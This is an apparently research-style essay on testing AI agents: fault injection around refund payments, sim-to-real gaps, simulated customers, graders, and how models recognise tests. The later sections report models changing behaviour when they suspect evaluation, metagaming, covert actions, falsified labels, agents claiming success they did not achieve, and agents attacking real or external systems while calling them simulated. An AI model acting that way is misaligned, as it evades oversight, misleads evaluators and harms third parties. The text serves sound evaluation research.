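With all its safeguards, the full harness ran at roughly one-seventh the speed of the simplest version, completing 3.0 actions per second instead of 20.6 on Windows and 41.9 instead of 318.8 on Linux. The median time per action on Windows rose by about 91 milliseconds, which would hardly matter to an agent that waits several seconds for its model. A bigger concern for a refund agent may be that the full harness wouldn't mark an action as complete without a saved record of it. When Xu made attempts to save these records fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved, and in a shop a person would have to deal with each one.

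The paper is a single-author preprint without peer review, and its data and code aren't public. Everything ran on one machine at a time, against a database that Xu controlled. Both platforms used the same code and 24 cases, so their matching results aren't an independent replication. The results are good evidence that preventing duplicates and resolving uncertainty are separate jobs, but they aren't enough to predict how a company's own payment system will behave.

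### Where the injector has to break the connection

For faults that a retry can clear, the published algorithm of *ReliabilityBench* returns an error message instead of running the tool. A refund that hits a simulated timeout has therefore never happened, so retrying it is always safe. An agent that blindly repeats every payment would do well on this test but pay some customers twice in live use. The benchmark's agents passed 98.75% of runs with only timeouts. *ReliabilityBench* interprets this as a sign of robust retrying, but its test can't detect duplicate payments, and neither can MCP-Injector.

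The tester needs faults on both sides of the payment.

| Where the fault occurs | What the injector does | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Before the payment | Returns a timeout without forwarding the request | An agent that assumes success or gives up too early |
| After the payment | Forwards the request, waits for the payment, discards the reply and returns a timeout | An agent that retries without checking |
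| While the request is delayed | Returns a timeout and lets the payment happen 90 seconds later | An agent that trusts an early, empty lookup |
| Between the payment and the harness's record of it | Stops the harness, then restarts it | A harness that forgets or repeats unfinished work |

The timeout must have the same wording and the same wait in the first three cases, or the agent could tell them apart. Li tested this by comparing the agent's first action after a timeout in matched runs with and without a hidden effect. The actions agreed in 87% of these pairs, compared with 82% for pairs of runs of the identical situation, so there was no sign that the timeout revealed which case had occurred.

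The tester then counts payments at the payment service, in a log that the agent and harness can't change. Comparing the final records can miss a duplicate, because two updates that set an order to "refunded" leave the same record as one, and an agent may reverse a second payment before the run ends. The agent's report is even less useful, since the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the Limbo runs that produced a duplicate.

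An agent can also reach the correct count by luck, as when it retries blindly and the first request happened to fail, so the customer gets exactly one refund. Liu and colleagues therefore judge the decision separately from the result. They count a retry as justified only if a valid key protects it, or if the evidence rules out both an existing payment and a later one. When they replayed one set of Luna's decisions against the possible hidden outcomes, 41 replays ended correctly, but 11 of these came from unjustified retries.

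The test should use the production prompt and retry settings, because both affect the result. Limbo's tasks include an instruction to perform every action exactly once. Without that instruction, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a check could resolve. When the software retried automatically before the model saw the error, the share of runs with every action done exactly once fell from 72% to 50%.

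The tester's choice of refund also matters. In Limbo, a second attempt to refund a whole charge returns an error, so retrying without checking the first attempt does no harm. But the water bottle is only part of a larger order, and a service that allows partial refunds might pay the same $54.04 again.

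## How live conditions differ from the replica

Suppose the refund agent completes 90% of its tasks in the replica. Its developer wants to know how many it will complete for real customers. Roboticists face the same question when they train a robot in a simulator and then switch on the real machine, and they call the difference the sim-to-real gap. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, apply the idea to language-model agents. For an agent π, the gap is

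G(π) = ψ_s(π) − ψ_r(π),

where ψ_s is the agent's score in simulation and ψ_r is its score on the same measure in reality. If the refund agent completes 75% of its tasks live, the gap is 15 percentage points. A negative gap means that the replica made the agent look worse than it is.

### Four places where a difference can enter

Liu and colleagues group the causes of the gap by the four elements of a Markov decision process, the usual mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step: what the agent observes, the actions it takes, how the environment responds, and the reward that measures how well things went. The web and office examples below are illustrations.

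| Part | In the replica | In live use | Counterpart in robotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent observes | The customer writes in English | The customer writes in Chinese | The real camera gives a noisier image |
| Which actions it has | The booking page accepts a typed date | The agent has to click through a pop-up calendar | The real motor moves less precisely |
| How the environment responds | The form always goes through | The site suspects a bot and asks for verification | The real floor has different friction |
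| What counts as success | The final database matches the expected one | The customer considers her problem solved | The simulated reward leaves out part of the real goal |

The paper is a research agenda with no experiments of its own, but it reports error rates from a study of tool calls in several languages. GPT-5 made errors in 13.5% of cases when the instruction was in English and 28.5% when it was in Chinese. For Qwen3-Next-80B, the rate rose from 5.5% to 46.5%. The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but filled in a value in the customer's language where the tool accepted only English. A replica whose simulated customers all write in English would not produce this error.

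The date example comes from *WebPageBench* (2026), a set of mock websites in which one switch replaces a pop-up calendar with an ordinary date field. Keeping the task and the condition for success the same isolates the effect of the date input on success rates better than most live comparisons can.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each part matters by disturbing 199 short, single-request tasks in 22 ways, most of them based on bug reports from agent software. Across 21 mostly small models, typos and rewordings reduced accuracy by less than 5%, runtime errors by roughly 30%, and misleading information about tools by roughly 40%. For example, a wrong tool's name might end in "_Fast". The researchers count this as a change to the reward, because speed and cost affect which tool is best. But the agent reads tool names as text, so they could equally count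 as part of what it observes.

None of the runs were live, so these figures don't show how much each part contributes to any gap between replica and live performance. The small effect on observation also depends on what the researchers chose to disturb, which didn't include the customer's language. An agent that stops after an access error gets no credit, although stopping is sometimes the right response.

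### What carries over from robotics

Robotics engineers have a well-tested remedy called domain randomisation. They vary the simulator's friction, lighting and other properties during training, so that real conditions are more likely to fall within the range the robot has trained on. Zhou and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on tasks with disturbed requests and tool descriptions. The model closed about 27% of the gap on runtime errors, which were not in its training. A tester can apply the same idea without any training by running the refund tasks in several versions of the replica with different page layouts, customers and error rates. If the agent's score changes a lot between versions, the tester has little reason to expect the live score to match any of them.

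The analogy is limited because a robot's performance usually drops outside the simulator when something it learned there doesn't hold in the real world. A company testing a refund agent usually hasn't trained the model in its replica. It uses the replica to measure the agent, so a gap between replica and live results means that the measurement is off, and retraining the agent may be the wrong response.

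Live conditions can change in response to a software agent, unlike the friction a robot meets on a real floor. Website owners redesign their pages and block automated visitors, and customers change what they say in response to the agent. A language model may also detect that it is being tested, which is not a concern with most robots. Software is easier to replicate than a floor, which no simulator reproduces exactly. A company can run the same order software in the replica as in production, though its customers are much harder to copy.

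### When people replace the simulated customer

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with people. They recruited 451 adults in the United States through an online platform and gave them written roles from 165 shop and airline tasks. Three people attempted each task, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers. They kept the agent, tools, policies and grading the same, so the runs differed mainly in who played the customer.

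They compared the customers' behaviour in four areas: how they write, how much information they give and when, how they ask questions and express doubt, and how they react when things go wrong. If a behaviour has the value M for a simulator and H for people, the similarity between them is

2 × min(M, H) / (M + H) × 100.

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people, which gives a similarity of about 48 out of 100 (2 × 15.3 / 64.3 × 100). Message length differed even more: 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's.

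The researchers averaged the scores for the four areas with two others, one for how closely the agent's success rates matched and one for how closely the simulator's ratings of the service matched people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Stronger models were not reliably more realistic as customers. Claude Opus 4 scored 59.2, slightly below the much older and smaller Claude 3 Haiku. Most of the behavioural measures are approximate because they rely on matching words. For example, the word "instead" counts as a change of strategy even when the agent has made no mistake.

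One task was to return an air purifier. The human customer gave a name and postcode when asked, had to repeat them after an error, and wasn't sure which order it was. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences, confirmed the item, order number and payment method in one message, and finished in three turns.

A simulated customer who provides the order number and patiently suggests another approach after a mistake makes the agent's job easier. The agent doesn't have to find the right order among several, and it gets a second chance when it goes wrong. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one.

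This 14-point difference is the largest inflation among 31 simulators, so a typical one would be smaller. The experiment doesn't establish how much of the difference comes from cooperation. Part of it may come from participants who misread their roles and caused failures that had nothing to do with the agent. The researchers used a model to filter out poor role-playing, but in a check of 51 conversations, a human reviewer had rejected 2 of the 36 that the model accepted.

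Telling a simulated user to be less cooperative can make it less like real users overall. On 50 tasks, the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks. But the share expressing uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, compared with 6% for people, and its overall similarity score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

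Changing only the model that simulates the customer can also shift an agent's score. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's retail tasks. It succeeded in 67.0% of them when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and in 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did.

They also had people in four countries try 18 of the tasks. Among participants in the United States, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after they took age, education and experience with AI into account. For participants aged 55 and over, the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 people. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, so the rates are out of date. But a test with one simulated customer would not reveal such a difference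 in any agent, so a company could conclude from the average score that the refund agent works without learning whether it fails more often for some groups of customers.

### When the grader and the customer disagree

The study with 451 people also asked participants whether the agent had completed the task. They judged that it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that failed τ-bench's automatic check, and that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those that passed.

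The automatic check and the customer disagree partly because the check accepts only one exact final database, so it rejects other reasonable solutions. But the customer can also be wrong, because she can't see the shop's records and may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids. We therefore can't tell from the disagreement how often the check was mistaken. It does show that a company needs to measure both customer satisfaction and the correctness of the records for the refund agent, because it can't infer one from the other.

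On a live website, the tester normally can't inspect the database, and often has a language model judge the run from screenshots and other records. *WebForge* (2026) cites a study in which GPT-4o agreed with people on only 68% of such judgments. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports 91.5% agreement for a newer method that uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also examines the browser's network requests, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier method. A difference of a few points between a replica score and a live score could still come from the judge. The tester can't rely on the agent's own report instead, because the agents in *WebPageBench* declared success far more often than the event log confirmed it.

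### Replica scores beside live scores

Few studies compare web agents on replicas and live sites with nothing else changed. *WebChoreArena* (2025) comes fairly close. It runs tedious web tasks on copies of a shop, a forum and a code-hosting site, and also tests three of the models on 70 tasks on real websites.

| Model | Replica | Live sites | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.4% | 5.7% | −2.3 |
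| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8% | 24.3% | 12.5 |
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 31.4% | 16.9 |

The two stronger models did clearly worse on the live sites, but the live tasks were different and may have been harder. GPT-4o's negative gap means little because its live score corresponds to 4 successes in 70. All three models are now old, and GPT-4o's result is mainly of historical interest.

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks, such as placing an order or applying for a job, across 144 live sites. (The similarly named ClawsBench is the benchmark of imitation office services.) A browser extension lets the agent use the real site but blocks the final request, so no order reaches the shop. Human annotators first completed every task under the same conditions, which shows that the tasks were possible at the time.

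Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 33.3% of the tasks, Qwen 3.5 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. All eight models failed the same 68 tasks. Many runs got stuck repeatedly trying to pass a site's bot defences, and many others reached the last page but never pressed the submit button. Zhang and colleagues point out that the same models score far higher on established benchmarks such as WebArena, which uses copies of websites.

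The tasks, harness and grading also differ between those scores, though, and *ClawBench* can count a run as a failure if a site blocks the agent. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) observes that a failure on a live site mixes what the agent couldn't do with what the site didn't allow. The resulting score is a fair measure of what a user would experience but a poor measure of the model's ability. GPT-5.4's low score may also have much to do with its harness, OpenClaw. The model averaged only 13 tool calls per task and often ended its runs early, and it had also refused some ClawsBench tasks in the same harness. Newer models have since appeared, so the 33.3% shouldn't be taken as the current limit.

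Online-Mind2Web has 300 tasks on 136 live sites. In April 2025, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reported that most agents completed only about 30% of the tasks, as judged by human evaluators. In October, the best result in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) was 42.3%, for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 40.0% in one harness and 36.7% in another, so the harness alone can shift a live score by a few points.

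Live sites also change between tests. *WebForge* cites a finding that 12% of a sample of tasks from the earlier Mind2Web collection had expired within a year. Live scores from different months may therefore come from somewhat different tests. *TimeWarp* (2026) predicts that stricter bot defences will make live testing even harder.

Even when a replica's software is accurate, its contents can differ from those of a live system in ways that affect results. *WorkWorlds* (2026) describes a simulated company built before its builders knew what the tasks would be. Three agents attempted eight tasks both there and in environments that experts built for each task. The pass rate was 68.0% in the company and 76.7% in the experts' environments, mainly because the agents found the evidence they needed more often in the experts' environments. When they found it, they did almost equally well in both. Neither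 setting was live, and eight tasks are very few. Still, real companies don't organize their files around an agent's next task, so a replica that contains only relevant records probably overstates how well the agent will do in live use.

### Why the error can go either way

Tests in a replica overstate an agent's ability when the replica leaves out difficult cases, such as customers who have forgotten their order number, and understate it when defects in the replica make a capable agent fail. The copied websites used in *WebChoreArena* have several such defects. The instructions tell agents not to export or download files because this won't work, and describe a menu that looks like a drop-down list but doesn't behave like one. OpenAI's Operator couldn't be tested at all because it failed to establish a secure connection to the copies.

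Simulated customers can also make an agent look less capable than it is. Four of the 31 simulators in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues were specially trained to imitate people, and the agent did worse with all four than with real people. The researchers attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated roles. For example, if a simulated customer doesn't ask for the refund its role calls for, the agent fails the task without making a mistake.

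Seshadri and colleagues found both errors in one experiment. They chose 18 tasks based on how often GPT-4o had succeeded in five runs with a simulated customer, with three tasks at each success rate from 0% to 100%.

| Success with simulated customers | Success with people in the United States |
|---|---|
| 0% | 30.8% |
| 60% | 39.0% |
| Average of all six levels | 45.2% |

The researchers' choice of tasks made the average with simulated customers 50%, which put it within five points of the average with people. The errors at individual levels were more than 20 points.

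Chance may explain part of the first row. An agent that fails a task five times may still have a 10% or 20% chance of completing it, so some improvement was likely in any new set of runs. Chance is a less convincing explanation for the second row. The agent averaged about 68% over all the shop tasks with this simulated customer, so repeating the 60% tasks should, if anything, give a slightly higher figure. But with only three tasks at each level, one unusual task could have a large effect.

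Errors that cancel can be misleading. Suppose the refund agent completes 90% of ordinary requests, but 20% of live requests are of difficult kinds that the replica lacks, and it completes only 40% of those. Its live success rate is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%.

Suppose also that a defect makes 10% of the replica's tasks impossible. The replica then gives a score of 0.9 × 90%, or 81%. The developer might conclude that the replica is accurate, although it has two errors that nearly cancel. Repairing the defect would raise the score to 90%, which is ten points too high. A close match between two averages is therefore weak evidence that a replica is faithful, and the tester should also compare results for each type of task.

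### Levels and rankings

A company choosing between two agents needs to know which is better. If it is deciding whether to let either of them issue refunds, it needs to know how often that agent will succeed. A replica can be good enough for the first decision and misleading for the second. If agents A and B have replica scores s and live scores r, the definition of the gap gives

s_A − s_B = (r_A − r_B) + (G_A − G_B).

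If the replica inflates both agents' scores by 15 points, the measured difference between them is still correct. The ranking reverses only if the replica inflates the weaker agent's score more than the stronger agent's, and the extra inflation exceeds the real difference between them.

In the *WebChoreArena* comparison, GPT-5 led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 11.5 points in the replica and 7.1 points on live sites. The three models ranked in the same order in both settings, but the top two scored about a third lower on live sites. GPT-5's live lead was only 5 of the 70 tasks. If we treat the two models' live results as independent, the 95% interval for that lead runs from about −8 to 22 points, so 70 tasks are too few to confirm that GPT-5 was better on live sites. The Singaporean and South Korean test environments showed a similar pattern, but neither was live.

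The gaps between agents may not be the same in live use as in a replica. In *WorkWorlds*, the experts' environments helped the three agents by different amounts, which changed the gaps between them. An agent that searches well gains less from a tidy replica than one that searches badly, so such a replica may favour the wrong agent. Simulated customers could similarly hide the advantage of an agent that asks good questions. The experiment with 451 people can't show whether they do, because only one agent served them.

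The size of a lead also depends on the grading. In *Same Executions, Different Gaps*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) regraded the same web-agent runs under different rules. Under one rule, the judge decided whether the agent had probably completed the task, and under another it required recorded evidence. Changing the rule could remove most of one agent's lead without changing which agent came first. They also found that making both agents' scores more accurate can make the estimated difference between them less accurate, if the original errors partly cancelled. In the equation above, this happens when a correction brings G_A and G_B closer to zero but further from each other.

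If a live site changes its checkout between two agents' runs, the difference in their results also reflects that change. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues that agents being compared should face the same kinds of task, access rules, grading and resource limits, even if the live site never behaves exactly the same way twice.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues suggest a cheaper alternative to repeating every test with people. Developers would compare many agents using simulated customers, then have people complete a smaller set of tasks that covers every area and includes easy and difficult ones. They would report whether the ranking and the main conclusions stayed the same. For the refund agent, the smaller set would also give a first estimate of the success rate with people, if the participants resemble the shop's customers. Developers should test at least two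 agents on the smaller set, because they can't check a ranking with only one.

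## How agents behave when they suspect a test

A replica that responds exactly as production would can still give a misleading result if the agent suspects it is being tested. Suppose the refund service fails and the agent has to tell the customer that no money has gone out. An agent that suspects its honesty is being tested may report the failure more carefully than it would to a real customer. An agent may also mistake a real payment service for a simulated one and be careless with real money.

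Let a be the share of test runs in which the agent suspects a test, h₁ its rate of honest reports in those runs and h₀ its rate in the others. The tester measures

a × h₁ + (1 − a) × h₀.

Suppose a hypothetical agent suspects a test in 40% of test runs, and is honest in 95% of those runs and 70% of the others. Its overall honesty rate in the test would be 80%. With real customers, who rarely make the agent suspicious, the rate would be close to 70%. This assumes that the suspicion itself causes the difference in honesty.

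### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Researchers need separate evidence for whether a model can tell a test from real use, whether its output states that it is in a test, and whether it behaves differently as a result.

| Claim | How to test it | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The model can tell | Show it records of tests and of real use, and ask which is which | Whether it noticed while it was working |
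| The model says so | Search its written reasoning for remarks about a test | Whether it also noticed when it said nothing |
| Its behaviour changes | Alter the signs of a test, keep the task the same and compare its actions | Whether the change is as large in live use |

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI measured the first two for GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They compared real ChatGPT conversations, replays of such conversations, and conventional tests. A separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full record and judged whether it came from a test. One monitor searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Another looked for reasoning about grading or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

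| Source of the runs | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding benchmark | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |

Reward hacking means scoring well without doing the task as intended. GPT-5.2 could recognise all of the reward hacking tests when asked, but mentioned an alignment test in only 1.2% of them. The recognition figures don't show what the model noticed during the task. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that all measurements made by asking the model directly have this weakness. None of the three columns shows that the model acted differently.

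### What gives a replica away

Most of the conventional tests were recognizable by their format. The copy of GPT-5.2 acting as judge relied largely on obvious signs like exam-style questions and requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Google's browser agent noticed obvious test addresses, and often also noticed sites that felt static or half-finished. A model may also know a public benchmark by name, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face incident.

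*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that any regular difference between tests and real use is enough for a model's behaviour to depend on it, including the structure of the prompts or the amount of noise in the conversation. A replica of a shop could have many such differences: customers called Dunn2 and Dunn3, a database with only four orders, or a mailbox containing only a message about a return. These are plausible cues, but how much each one contributes is unknown. A tester could look for cues by giving a model pairs of records, one live and one from the replica, and asking which is live and why.

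### Whether an injected fault is a cue

Injected failures may also make an agent suspect a test. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), a reproduction of the Hugging Face incident, describes an agent running on the model GLM 5.2 that had to fetch a file through a broken proxy. The agent reasoned that a working sandbox would have returned the file, so this had to be a benchmark testing whether it would use the proxy, give up or invent data. Across the experiment, the agents' most common suspicion was that they were being tested on whether they would avoid fabrication in an impossible task, which is what many failure tests measure.

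GLM 5.2 also considered that the task might be measuring its abilities, and settled on that explanation. It then tried workarounds outside the task's limits. Suspicion can therefore make an agent more honest or more reckless, depending on what it thinks the test rewards. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) makes the similar point that a model can correctly recognise an alignment test and still wrongly conclude that it should follow every instruction.

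No published study appears to have measured whether an injected fault makes agents more likely to suspect a test. The example above has no matched run with a working proxy, so the agent might have become suspicious without the fault. A tester could run the same refund tasks with and without the fault and count the agent's remarks about being tested before and after the point where the fault occurs. One timeout is probably less suspicious than a refund tool that never works, but that is a guess.

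Comparing faulted runs with fault-free control runs normally cancels out the effects of anything artificial about the replica, because both groups share it. But if the fault itself makes the agent more suspicious, that added suspicion occurs only in the faulted runs. The measured effect then combines the agent's response to the failure with its response to suspecting a test.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

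In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported an experiment in which they added remarks about being tested to a model's written reasoning or removed them. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, this changed how often the model took covert actions, such as concealing or misreporting something important. OpenAI also describes the effect on its o3 model as causal. This is better evidence than a comparison of runs in which the model happened to mention a test with runs in which it didn't, because the researchers decided which runs contained the remarks. However, the edited reasoning may differ from what the model would have written itself.

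Comparing runs in which a model suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't can mislead, because the runs may come from different environments. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* found that GPT-5 reasoned about grading in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Awareness and covert actions were linked overall, but differences between the test environments explained the link. If an environment looks artificial and also gives a model little reason to deceive, the model will both suspect a test and act honestly, even when the suspicion has no effect on its honesty.

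Agents don't always behave better as they become more likely to suspect a test. One stage of o3's training aimed at abilities and contained no alignment tests. Over that stage, the share of alignment-test samples in which o3 mentioned such tests rose from 2% to 20.6%. In many of the environments, misaligned actions stayed about as common or became more common.

Researchers can also steer a model by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. Anthropic used steering to suppress the patterns associated with evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.6. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes the model's system card, which reports that some kinds of misbehaviour became modestly more common, particularly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse, while other tests changed little. This could mean that ordinary tests make the model look safer than it is. Anthropic also offers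 another explanation, that wondering about a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and would help it in live use too. A refund agent that suspects a customer of testing its limits may be detecting fraud, so suppressing that suspicion could make the agent perform worse in the test than it would with real customers.

Behaviour can also depend on test cues by accident, for example because training left the model worse at handling unfamiliar inputs. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* distinguishes this from strategic dependence, where the model adapts its behaviour to pursue different goals in different settings, and notes that the two look the same within a test. The distinction matters for fixing the model, but the test score is misleading in both cases.

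### Awareness in the latest agent tests

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports on 54,218 coding tasks that employees had originally given to earlier models. OpenAI kept each conversation up to the last turn and had GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, complete that turn with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of runs and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original conversations was 0.76%, but those involved several earlier models, so the simulation may not account for the whole difference.

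Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. When OpenAI looked only at tasks in which neither model had said it might be in a test, the difference was about 57%. Stated suspicion therefore doesn't explain why Astra received fewer flags, though suspicion that the models didn't express still could.

In tests that Apollo Research designed to reveal deception and sabotage, Astra expressed awareness of being tested in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5, and in 50.6% at the maximum setting. In one environment, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment, because Astra often expressed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short. Ivanov, quoting the system card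 of Claude Opus 4.6 in a forum post, reports that Apollo had similar difficulty with that model.

Models also differ widely in how often they suspect a test on the same tasks. In *Trilemma* (2026), seven open models played office assistants in 70 runs with five roles each. A judge found signs of awareness in 140 of the 350 roles. The agent suspected an evaluation in 90 roles, and two DeepSeek models accounted for 71 of these. Each of the other five models suspected one in at most a fifth of its roles. A tester who replaces the model behind a refund agent therefore has to measure the new model's awareness.

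### When agents take real systems for simulated ones

The UK's AI Security Institute put Astra in simulated hacking tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra attacked external software projects. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500. Astra often considered, correctly, that the environment might be simulated. If it attacks only when it correctly suspects a simulation, the result is weak evidence of what it would do to real systems.

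Models can also mistake real systems for tests, as the incidents at real organisations showed. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that someone had staged them. Anthropic tested whether such beliefs drove the attack by editing the evidence in the record and restarting the model from chosen points. Clearer signs that the systems were real made Mythos 5 acknowledge possible harm more often but didn't meaningfully change its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown single tool responses without the earlier conversation, were also much more likely to judge them real. The model's claim that everything was simulated therefore seems to have been more an excuse for the attack than a cause of it.

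Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Anthropic later recreated the situation in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world.

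Live shops contain data that looks like test data, such as a one-cent order or a customer whose surname is Test. A refund agent's instructions should therefore apply the same rules whether or not the agent believes an order is real, and a refund limit enforced outside the model shouldn't depend on that belief.

### The case that stated suspicion matters little

Some remarks about tests reflect a model's manner of speaking. *Evaluation Awareness*, a digest of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Mythos Preview made about 30% more such remarks than Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic attributed mainly to more frequent refusals and a new way of phrasing them. Suspicion can also be mistaken. GPT-5.2 classified some real conversations as tests, and these mostly came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. *OpenAI-HuggingFace* argues that awareness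 probably affected its results but was not the main cause of the behaviour, noting that OpenAI's agents had also recognised the benchmark during the real incident.

Ivanov argues that it is acceptable for models to suspect tests during real use, as long as they can't distinguish the two. The formula from the refund example shows why. If suspicion has the same effect in both settings, and a_t and a_l are its rates in testing and live use, the error in the test score is

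(a_t − a_l) × (h₁ − h₀).

The error is zero if suspicion is equally common in testing and live use, or if it doesn't affect behaviour. With the earlier numbers and no suspicion in live use, the error is 0.4 × 25, or 10 percentage points. In handmade alignment tests, the two rates of suspicion can differ greatly, as they did for GPT-5.2, so a tester who dismisses the problem there has to show that suspicion doesn't change what the agent does.

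### Tasks rebuilt from real use

Replaying real conversations reduces the difference between the two rates. Williams and colleagues take a user's conversation with an earlier model, remove identifying information, cut it off after one of the user's messages, and have the new model write the next response. They count misbehaviour in these responses to forecast misbehaviour in live use, then compare the forecast with what happened after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total.

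When the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts did so in 7. The models' lower awareness of being tested may have helped, but the replays also represented ordinary use better, and the comparison can't separate the two effects. Some forecasts were far off. The replays predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something in 1.7 of every 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and production.

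Agents are harder to replay because their tools depend on records that have since changed. To replay about 120,000 internal coding runs, the researchers had a second model simulate the tools with four aids: the original run, the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only access to network services. A judging model saw a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% with all of them, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. In the later comparison with Astra, the figure was 42.6%.

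The record of the original run may be the most useful aid for failure tests, because it lets the simulator reproduce outages that really occurred. Williams and colleagues say that unexpected tool failures often lead to misaligned behaviour. A shop could replay conversations in which its payment service had timed out, so that a realistic error message would appear at a realistic moment. OpenAI also built tests from failures it had observed internally in a long-running agent, and says that improving the agent on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

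Privacy limits this method. The ChatGPT replays used only conversations from people who allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, and they left out business customers, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. A shop's records contain names, addresses and payment details. Replacing these with obvious placeholders would give the agent a new clue that it is being tested, so the shop needs invented details that stay consistent across the order, the payment and the emails. Outside testers usually can't get such records. Forecasts based on public chats from 2023 and 2024 were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private data.

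Replays also miss rare events. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have about a 10% chance of including it. A replay of old conversations also can't show what an agent will do with a tool the earlier agent didn't have.

### Why silence proves little

A model that never mentions a test may still have noticed it. In one environment OpenAI used for o3, where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of samples between a late stage of training and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI says it can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned not to write down its reasoning about oversight.

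Measurements inside the model could in principle settle this. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models of 7 to 49 billion parameters. They recorded each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts. In each pair, the model was told in one prompt that it was talking to a real user and in the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They used the average difference in activity between the two as a detector. At the best layer of every model, the detector scored above 0.7 at separating real chats from test questions, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and the detector's readings barely predicted which answers contained such signs (the correlation never exceeded 0.19).

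The detector may have picked up on differences in subject and style between real chats and test questions, so its results don't show that the models knew they were being tested and kept quiet. For four of the six models, it predicted remarks about tests no better than a random direction in the model's activity. When Heidari and colleagues steered Qwen3-8B and two Olmo3 models towards the "evaluator" side, all three mentioned tests more often, so the detector has some connection to what models say. None of the prompts involved an agent with tools, and a company that pays to use a model over the internet usually can't run such a detector because it can't see the model's internal activity.

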